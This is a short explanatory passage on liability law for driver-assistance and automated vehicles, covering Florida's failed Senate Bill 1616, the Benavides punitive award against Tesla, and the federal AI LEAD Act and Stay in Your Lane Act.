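Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, according to Electrek, but its sponsor, Tom Leek, can file it again. He is tentatively in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections. State records show that a firm working for Tesla had recently begun lobbying on liability for driver-assistance systems.

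Predictable limits on punitive damages would reduce the uncertainty that Smith describes. They would also have mattered greatly in *Benavides*, where most of the award against Tesla was punitive. But the best safety evidence comes from driverless taxis, so it gives little support to a law protecting manufacturers of systems that still need a human to watch the road, which are also the systems where the human is easiest to blame.

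Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would widen liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, so victims would depend less on differences between state laws. The Stay in Your Lane Act, from Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would require manufacturers of automated vehicles to define each system's operational design domain and prevent the system from operating outside it. It would then be hard for a manufacturer to blame a driver for using the system on an unsuitable road. Both bills were still awaiting a vote at the start of 2026. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.
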